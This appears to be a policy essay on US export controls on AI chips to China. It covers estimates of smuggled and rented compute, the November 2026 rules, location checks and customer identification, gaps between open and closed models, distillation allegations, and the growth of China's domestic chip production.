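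For Washington, the most worrying part of the comparison with the 1990s is the pace of technical change. The tier 3 limit rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and AI chips get faster by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The amount of plutonium in a bomb, by contrast, does not fall much from one decade to the next. But fast change can also help the leading country. The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, argues that the Soviet Union condemned itself to backwardness by copying American chips, because a copied design was out of date by the time a factory could make it. Tiers could therefore preserve a lead for a long time, even as falling training costs bring any fixed level of ability within reach. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the danger is a rival getting ahead or a rival reaching a certain level of ability.

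Excluded countries get little in exchange for restraint. The Diffusion Rule's larger allowances for approved companies would have slightly resembled what Article IV offers. No rule has offered China anything comparable, and the leading states and firms have made no promise like the one in Article VI to limit their own AI.

Inspection of chips is weak at present, but it could be easier than nuclear inspection in one respect, because losing track of eight H100s matters very little, whereas eight kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb. However, finding a computer does not reveal what it is calculating, a problem that American officials had in the 1990s and that proposals for AI inspection have to deal with.

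None of the earlier systems had a target like China. Lind and Mastanduno point out that China is deeply integrated into the world economy and that Chinese firms, unlike Soviet ones, successfully adapt and improve the technology they obtain. America's allies also have more trade to lose with China than they had with the Soviet Union, and they see China as a less immediate threat.

The nuclear comparison has two further weaknesses. First, a government could give up the bomb and still have nuclear electricity, but the same AI chips can serve a hospital or an army, so it is much harder to offer the civilian benefit while withholding the military one. Second, the nuclear ranking put both superpowers at the top, and the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The chip ranking puts China, the second-strongest AI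 power, near the bottom, which gives it a strong reason to help others get around the restrictions.

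## Smuggling and rented computing power

Chinese companies are near the bottom of the American ranking, but they have obtained or rented large numbers of the best American chips. Some buy from middlemen who resell chips through third countries, and some have bought through their own subsidiaries abroad. Many rent computing power in foreign data centres, which American rules allowed until November 2026. By one careful count, smuggled and rented chips together give China slightly more AI computing power than its own factories and legal imports do.

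### Resale through third countries

IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study, described the smuggling as limited but likely to grow. CNAS (2025) later extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, though the true number could have been between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

The estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which uses two methods. On the export side, it takes the smuggling alleged in indictments and news investigations, discounts it for error, and scales it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gives about 700,000. The agreement between the two results is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because some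 cases are used in both calculations.

Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling depends most on the share it assumes has come to light. It puts that share at about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible.

The allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine tenths of them. In one, the US Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China, in April and May 2025. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may be in China, but this is unproven, and Epoch AI's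 model allows for none having gone there. Proven cases are much smaller. A plea deal in the Hao Global case, for example, covers 1,776 chips.

Trade records offer a separate check. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per chip in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap is suggestive at best. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions and found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought within about six months. These numbers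 are tiny, but they come from public documents, which suggests that some buyers are not very worried about being noticed.

### Subsidiaries and rented chips

For a year after May 2025, some sellers were unsure whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence to buy advanced chips. According to Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026), a source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had been sold to such subsidiaries because of this uncertainty. Nvidia said the confusion had not affected it, because the Commerce Department had told it by letter that the requirement still applied. The evidence for the figure is very weak, since it comes from one anonymous source and Nvidia has a commercial interest in the matter.

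Renting is easier to document, because until recently nobody had a reason to hide it. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent use of 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. Tencent's deal was about 45 times the size that now requires a licence, and INF Tech's was about seven times that size if its chips were also B200s. Fortune (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take them home.

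The total is much harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, added up known and suspected projects, allowed for undiscovered ones, and arrived at about 1 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a wider range. Chinese companies could in principle be renting up to 9 million H100-equivalents, which is what remains of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide after subtracting those that American laboratories use or that nobody offers for rent. Press reports and company statements account for 670,000, which King thinks is closer to the true figure. The most recent estimate, published in October 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was 1 million H100-equivalents rented in 2026, with 2.8 million expected by the end of 2027 (ServerNews, 2026).

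| Route | Central estimate | Range | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 2024 | CNAS |
| Smuggling | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | To the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | To the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Subsidiaries | Hundreds of thousands of chips | None given | May 2025 to May 2026 | Reuters' source |
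| Renting | 1.03 million H100-equivalents | 600,000 to 1.8 million | April 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Renting | 670,000 H100-equivalents | Up to 9 million | May 2026 | King |

Adding the rows together could count some chips twice. If a Chinese subsidiary buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia and uses them remotely from Beijing, those chips can appear under both subsidiaries and renting. The smuggling estimates are also sensitive to new information. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news about the Supermicro case alone.

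Rented chips abroad are probably useful for large training runs. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in South-East Asia to train their latest models. ChinaTalk doubts that such chips are much use because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre, but the heavy communication in training takes place between chips in the same building. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

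### When evasion pays

A smuggler expects to make money when the extra profit times the chance of success is greater than the loss from being caught times the chance of being caught. Suppose a dealer buys 1,000 chips for $30 million, roughly the price in the known cases. According to Epoch AI, buyers in China may pay 1.5 to 2 times the original price. At 1.5 times, the dealer makes an extra $15 million.

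| Chance of being caught | Expected gain | Loss that would cancel it | The same, if the price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $13.5 million | $135 million | $270 million |
| 25% | $11.25 million | $45 million | $90 million |
| 80% | $3 million | $3.75 million | $7.5 million |

The chances are Epoch AI's range for the share of smuggling that is detected, which is not quite the same as a dealer's risk on a single shipment. Still, they show how much the penalty needed depends on detection. If investigators catch one shipment in four, the penalty must total $45 million. Seizing the chips accounts for $30 million of that, leaving a $15 million fine. If investigators catch the dealer only after the sale, the whole amount has to come from fines and confiscated profits. Prison would deter many people more than fines or confiscation, but only if a cooperating government can arrest them. Selling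 restricted chips is not illegal in China, so dealers there run little risk.

Washington can also make smuggling less profitable by allowing legal sales. Demand on the grey market seemed to fall in July 2025, when the United States again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. But allowing such sales partly defeats the purpose of the controls.

While renting computing power was legal, customers risked no penalty and paid no smuggler's premium. Tom's Hardware notes that rented capacity may be shared with other customers and depends on somebody else's building schedule. But Nvidia won't service a large cluster of smuggled chips when they break. For most commercial work, a company that could rent would have had little reason to smuggle.

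Large rentals now need a licence, so data-centre operators must weigh the extra income from an unlicensed lease against the risk of being caught. For example, an operator might lease 2,000 chips to a Chinese company without a licence for $1,000 a year more per chip than anyone else would pay, gaining $2 million a year. If Washington found out and refused it any more chips, it might lose $50 million in future business, so the lease would stop being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reached 4%. The smuggler in the middle row of the table faces a similar loss but breaks even at 25%. An operator is easier to deter than a middleman who can close one company and open another, because it has a known address and a bank loan and will need new chips in a few years.

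This only works if the operator has other customers. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the operator gains the entire profit on the lease. At $20 million a year, it would accept a risk of up to 29%. Many operators are in something like this position. Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese owners or tenants account for more than 45% of data-centre capacity in Malaysia and Thailand.

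### After the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies reacted to the threat of a rule before BIS announced it. BIS had been studying legal rentals since August, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). On 12 November Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad*, 2026). BIS announced the rule four days later.

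On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with anything covered by American export rules, which BIS will refuse by default. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips but did not allege that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean investigations are continuing. The day after the listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said that the country's investment agency would advise every data centre not to host or serve the seven firms, according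 to Faisal's *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (2026).

The listing came very late. American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then held up the listing for months although the Treasury Secretary wanted it.

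Nvidia then went further than the rule required. On 26 November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which repeats the report. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) cites one executive's complaint that there was no guidance on how cloud companies should apply for the new licences.

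Banks reacted too, withholding about $500 million of credit from a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease chips to ByteDance, according to the summary of the *Financial Times* story in seldon.report's *26 November 2026* (2026). Data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, and Garcia Herrero finds that local banks are the largest known lenders. She estimates that 32% of capacity in the four countries is linked to China, or up to 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. American cloud companies might take over some of the space, since they don't need the new country licences. The rule would then transfer business from Asian owners to American ones, which would not win it support from Malaysia's government.

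The likely effect on Chinese developers is delay. Garcia Herrero expects them to lose mainly training capacity, which could slow their efforts to catch up with American models because Chinese chips cannot yet make up the shortfall. They may still have some access, since BIS can grant licences. Tan noted in May that Chinese companies could also lawfully rent chips inside the United States, and the November rule does not cover such rentals.

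### Location checks, customer identification and inspectors

The Chip Security Act in the 2026 defence bill would require a way to tell whether a chip has been diverted. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within five milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may just be busy. The check can clear honest owners with little effort and leave inspectors fewer chips to look for.

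Such checks could have shown within days whether Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors were still in South-East Asia. They would not detect a company in Beijing renting chips, because it can use them remotely without moving them. A smuggler might also evade the checks by keeping chips offline or extracting their keys, and many chips already sold may lack the necessary functions. Nvidia has campaigned against backdoors and remote "kill switches" in chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. This is a good objection to a switch that lets Washington turn off a foreign customer's hardware, but a weaker one to a location check that only answers a timing signal. Foreign buyers may still not trust an American promise that the check does nothing else.

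The obvious remedy for rented chips is customer identification ("know your customer"), which would require cloud companies to find out who is really using their machines. BIS already demands this from Chinese buyers of H200s. Tan lists the difficulties: a customer can hide behind a shell company, disguise its location or divide its work among several providers. Cloud companies would bear most of the cost of vetting, and some might switch to Chinese chips to avoid it. That risk is small for now, because China has few chips to export. Even if it caught no one, identification would replace guesses that range from 670,000 to 9 million with an actual figure. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

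More inspectors would raise the chance of being caught, which affects the decision to smuggle more than anything else. Congress's auditors have found that hardware exports alone already stretch BIS, according to Tan. Inspectors cost little compared with a trade in which one case involves $2.5 billion. But inspections don't always work. One broker's $120 million order was so large that it triggered a visit from Nvidia's own staff, and Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted. American and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed in 2025, but BIS did not decide to list it until more than a year later. Washington has also tried to share the work. In March 2025 it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported, though a government that wants data centres has mixed feelings about policing their suppliers.

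Chipmakers such as Nvidia object to all these measures, arguing that wide access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Huang has said that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to replace it. Tan adds that Washington can cut off rented computing power only once, and that holding back the threat may be worth more than carrying it out early. Chinese customers of American cloud companies are also easier for American intelligence to watch. But dependence is useful to Washington only if Washington is prepared to exploit it at some point, and Beijing was already pushing companies towards domestic chips while rentals were unrestricted.

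### How far the leaks narrow the gap

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. About 904,000 of these come from its own chipmakers, 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 1.03 million from renting. Smuggling and renting together roughly double what China would otherwise have, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from about 7% to 14%. The estimates have wide ranges, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger.

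Rhodium Group's forecast gives a similar result. If Washington strictly enforced its limits on smuggling and renting and also withdrew the H200 licences, American computing power would be 12 times China's in 2027 instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy between strict controls and deal-making is more likely than either.

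On these figures, smuggling and renting have not closed the gap between the tiers. China still has far less computing power than the United States, even counting every known form of evasion, and the AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that controls make computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. But smuggling and renting still badly weaken the tiers, because a few hundred thousand good chips are evidently enough for China to stay close, though too few to lead or to serve a very large number of users. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, yet it puts the best Chinese models only six and a half months behind.

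The November rule has made the remaining gap depend much more on enforcement. Washington can't control smuggled chips, but they wear out and fall behind newer models. Rented chips are the larger source, at more than a third of China's total by ChinaTalk's count, and the companies that own them must keep buying from Nvidia. If BIS polices those companies seriously, China could lose most of that share within a year or two. If it treats them as it treated Megaspeed, the rentals will continue and become harder to measure.

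## How AI capability spreads without the best chips

Strict enforcement against smugglers and data-centre operators would leave Chinese companies with fewer good chips, but AI capability can also spread through published weights, distillation and more efficient training. A company can combine these routes by using distillation and more efficient training to build a model, then publishing its weights.

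### The gap between open and closed models

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier gaps at release include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1,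 so there is no clear trend. The true gaps may be longer, because closed developers may have reached these scores in private first.

Other researchers have measured performance on particular kinds of task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking and defence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long a person would take. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

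| What the measure covers | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (3 months) | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Long tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

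Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public benchmarks probably make open models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. The shorter estimates of the gap are therefore less reliable than those based on private benchmarks. But rankings also vary for reasons other than such preparation. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53.

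Mozilla finds that both open and closed models can do work that would take a person less than eight hours. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so open models' 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. For open models, that length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year, but their steady lag on other measures gives little reason to expect that.

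The cyber gap, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, has narrowed but not closed. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that a joint British and American evaluation put Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. Moonshot also deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training data, which lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model scored 33%, so even the weakened version is far better at hacking, and someone with enough chips and data could train the missing skills back in.

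### What distillation can transfer

To distil a strong model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The developer needs accounts with the strong model's maker, but needs far less computing power than the maker used to train that model.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can produce large gains. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how developers trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. After this training, the largest Qwen model solved 72.6%, but the smallest solved only 28.9%, so a small model cannot learn everything R1 can do. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

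Epoch AI also lists reasons why distillation cannot fully make up for having less compute. A distilled model may do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Learning to reason across many kinds of task usually requires a model to practise by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute. A developer can also protect its best model from distillation by offering it only to selected customers, because a rival has to query a model to distil it. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that a company with a tenth of its rival's compute can use distillation to reduce its disadvantage, perhaps several times over, but not eliminate it.

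### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of setting up more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and sending its Claude models more than 16 million prompts. In June it told officials in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had run the largest such campaign it knew of. Both accusations appear in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If the 16 million answers averaged only 250 tokens each, they would total the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1, so the campaigns alleged in February were big enough to be useful, even divided among three companies.

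In July, the US government threatened sanctions on Chinese companies for allegedly stealing American technology. China replied that American companies had trained their models on Chinese data, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory of distillation, or extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

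China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. Its spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that calling it an attack was a double standard. The ministry also promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is common, since OpenAI and others routinely distil their own large models into small ones. But Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to copy somebody else's model, and a general defence of distillation doesn't answer that complaint.

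Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI hold the account records and both gain if Washington restricts their Chinese competitors. The records can show that someone collected the answers, but not how much those answers improved a particular model. EconoTimes points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures, which by October covered seven Chinese laboratories, measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The newsletter Interconnects argues in *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that distillation explains at most a small part of Kimi K3's strength, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments. Most likely, the campaigns happened and saved Chinese developers time and compute, but these companies would have strong models without them.

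By the end of September, the known American response had consisted mostly of warnings and threats. Washington also debated a ban affecting open models but decided against it, according to Mozilla. Distillation is also hard to block technically. Martindale (2026) explains in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a company may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly easily, but a distiller can also buy other people's conversations with the model. A developer could hardly prevent such sales without watching every customer.

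### How quickly the required compute falls

Suppose that training a model to a certain level of ability takes C₀ operations today, and that better methods divide the requirement by g every year. After t years the requirement is:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

A country that can afford C operations must wait until C(t) has fallen to C, which takes log(C₀/C) / log(g) years.

Choosing g is difficult because estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. An older estimate, quoted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is 2.83. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a much higher rate by looking only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

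California's SB 53 and China's draft export controls both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A country that runs 3,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their top speed can perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that threshold. With 300 chips, it can perform about 10²⁴.

| Yearly gain (g) | Compute needed after one year | Wait with 3,000 H100s | Wait with 300 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
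| 3 (close to the older estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10²⁵ | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 (MIRI) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 months | 1.1 years |

A country with the 49,901 H100-equivalents that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed would not have to wait. If it put them all in one cluster, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The largest training runs already exceed 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶. Starting from that figure would add about eight months to each wait in the row for a tenfold gain.

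The amount of compute used to train a model is a poor guide to how hard the model will be to match. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The model scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index than Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much compute by the same estimates. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the gap does not mean that methods improved 86-fold in half a year.

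The table is probably too optimistic for the country with 300 chips, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as described by Epoch AI, compares the transformer, the design most language models now use, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer cut the required compute 6.3-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress works like this, a country that never trains large models will not get the full yearly gain. But the experiments were tiny by modern standards, so the conclusion about large models rests on a long extrapolation.

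A country also has to learn the better methods. In 2019 OpenAI described how it designed and trained GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Epoch AI thinks that much of the improvement comes from better data, some of which is generated by stronger models. g would fall for a country that relies on other people's models for its data if those models became unavailable.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if efficiency keeps improving, governments will first have to lower their compute thresholds and will eventually be unable to monitor training, for example once a single consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100 running for a year can perform about 10²² operations. After about four years of tenfold annual efficiency gains, or about eight years of threefold gains, that would be enough to train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶-operation model.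 Both estimates assume the gains apply equally to very small training runs, which is doubtful.

### Why access can spread while the lead lasts

Better methods also help the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of such improvements. The **access effect** is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more people can reach it. The **performance effect** is that a given investment buys more performance over time, so everyone already investing gets better results. The paper adapts both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied them to data.

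In one model of AI progress, performance depends on how much money is spent on training, how many operations the hardware provides per dollar, and how efficiently algorithms use those operations. Better hardware or algorithms improve the performance available at every level of spending, so small and large investors both benefit. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A student could then afford what had once required a research budget, but a company that still had $1,000 to spend could train a much better model.

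To illustrate the lag between countries, suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, both quadruple their compute every year, and both improve their methods tenfold a year. Fourfold growth is realistic for the leader, since Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing at about that rate, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Each side's capability then grows as if its compute rose 40-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's old position after log(10) / log(40) years, or seven and a half months, and stays that far behind. If distillation reduces the tenfold disadvantage to threefold, the lag falls to about three and a half months. Both results are close to the measured gaps, but g is so uncertain that this could be luck.

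If the November 2026 rule and stricter policing stopped the follower's compute from growing at all, the lag would rise from three and a half months to about eight within a year, starting from the threefold disadvantage. The follower would still reach every level that the leader had passed, but with a longer delay each time. Chip controls can therefore greatly lengthen the lag even though they never permanently deny anyone a particular ability.

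Pilz and colleagues describe an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Followers catch up on these tasks as leaders approach the ceiling. For example, software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so no amount of compute gives anyone a meaningful lead at that task.

### Withheld weights and AI that speeds up research

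*Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, and claimed it could rival models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba had already offered Qwen3-Max only as a service in September 2025, so this was not a complete change of course. Among other companies, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Meta, which had argued publicly for open models, moved towards closed ones.

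When a Chinese company withholds its weights, countries that depend on downloads fall further behind both China and the United States, though China itself falls no further behind the United States. If Moonshot had also kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the gap on Raschka's measure would still have been no more than 177 days, because Amazon had published Ergo. Users have some protection against a policy change in either country because companies in both publish weights. Beijing's proposed licences for new weights or another American attempt at a ban could reduce that protection.

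AI that speeds up AI research could have a larger effect. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

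Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in a 2023 footnote. A company with better models and more chips can run more and better automated researchers, whose discoveries make its chips more productive. Even if the gap stayed at three months, it would represent more progress, because a leader progressing twice as fast would do in three months what used to take six.

The lead may not keep growing. New methods need testing, and most of AI companies' compute already goes on experiments, so automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for chips. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises another argument, by Phil Trammell, that millions of automated researchers may be hard to organise, because somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. Followers can also use AI for research, including open models that are only a few months old. But the need for experiments is a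 bigger obstacle for followers, because leaders have far more chips to run them on.

### Reaching a level, staying ahead and running many copies

Much of the value of AI comes from reaching a fixed level of ability. Researchers at McGill University adapted a Qwen model to 20 African languages, as Rohozinski describes in *Sovereignty by Download*, and the users of such a model lose nothing when a laboratory in California releases a stronger one. Most corporate tasks don't require the smartest model available either, as Axios observed in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter. Some dangers also depend on a fixed level of ability. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after stronger models appeared, unless those models had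 produced a defence.

A lead matters more where people compete directly. Pilz and colleagues cite financial trading and lawsuits, where a slightly better model can win most of the reward. In cybersecurity, a lead helps defenders only if they use the time to fix flaws, so a hospital that takes a year to install updates gets no protection from a four-month lead.

The number of copies of a model that a country can run may matter as much to its military and economic power as how good the model is. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Allowing 40 chips per copy, to leave a little room for users' requests, the country with 3,000 H100s could run 75 copies. A Chinese company that rented the most it can without an American licence, about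 760 H100s, could run 19. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run about 30,000 copies of a model that size.

One copy can serve many people at once, so 75 copies might be plenty for a government's civil servants. They would not be enough to search all of a country's software for flaws quickly, or to run thousands of automated researchers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates from the prices of open models that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so the same 3,000 chips might do the work of 225 copies a year later. But the leader's chips would become more productive at the same rate, and the leader would also have bought more of them.

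## China's own chips and its counter-measures

Chinese developers would have much less reason to smuggle or rent American chips if Chinese factories made enough good ones. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Each is less powerful than an Nvidia H100, so together they equal only about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship this year. Some people who follow export controls conclude from such figures that the controls may be holding China back, while others conclude that they may be helping to build a second supplier that Washington can't control.

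### What China has to replace

China's position is strongest in chip design. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the four-year-old H100, though it reads its memory about as fast. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

Most Chinese chip companies own no factories, and some send their designs to TSMC or Samsung. American rules used to let a foundry make such a chip without a licence if it certified that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The BIS rule of November 2026 ended this exemption for Chinese designs at 16 nanometres and below, which include many chips for phones and cars. The Economic Observer (2026), a Chinese newspaper, reports unconfirmed market rumours that TSMC has suspended the affected orders. Shares in three Chinese designers fell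 by between 8% and 20% on the day the rule took effect.

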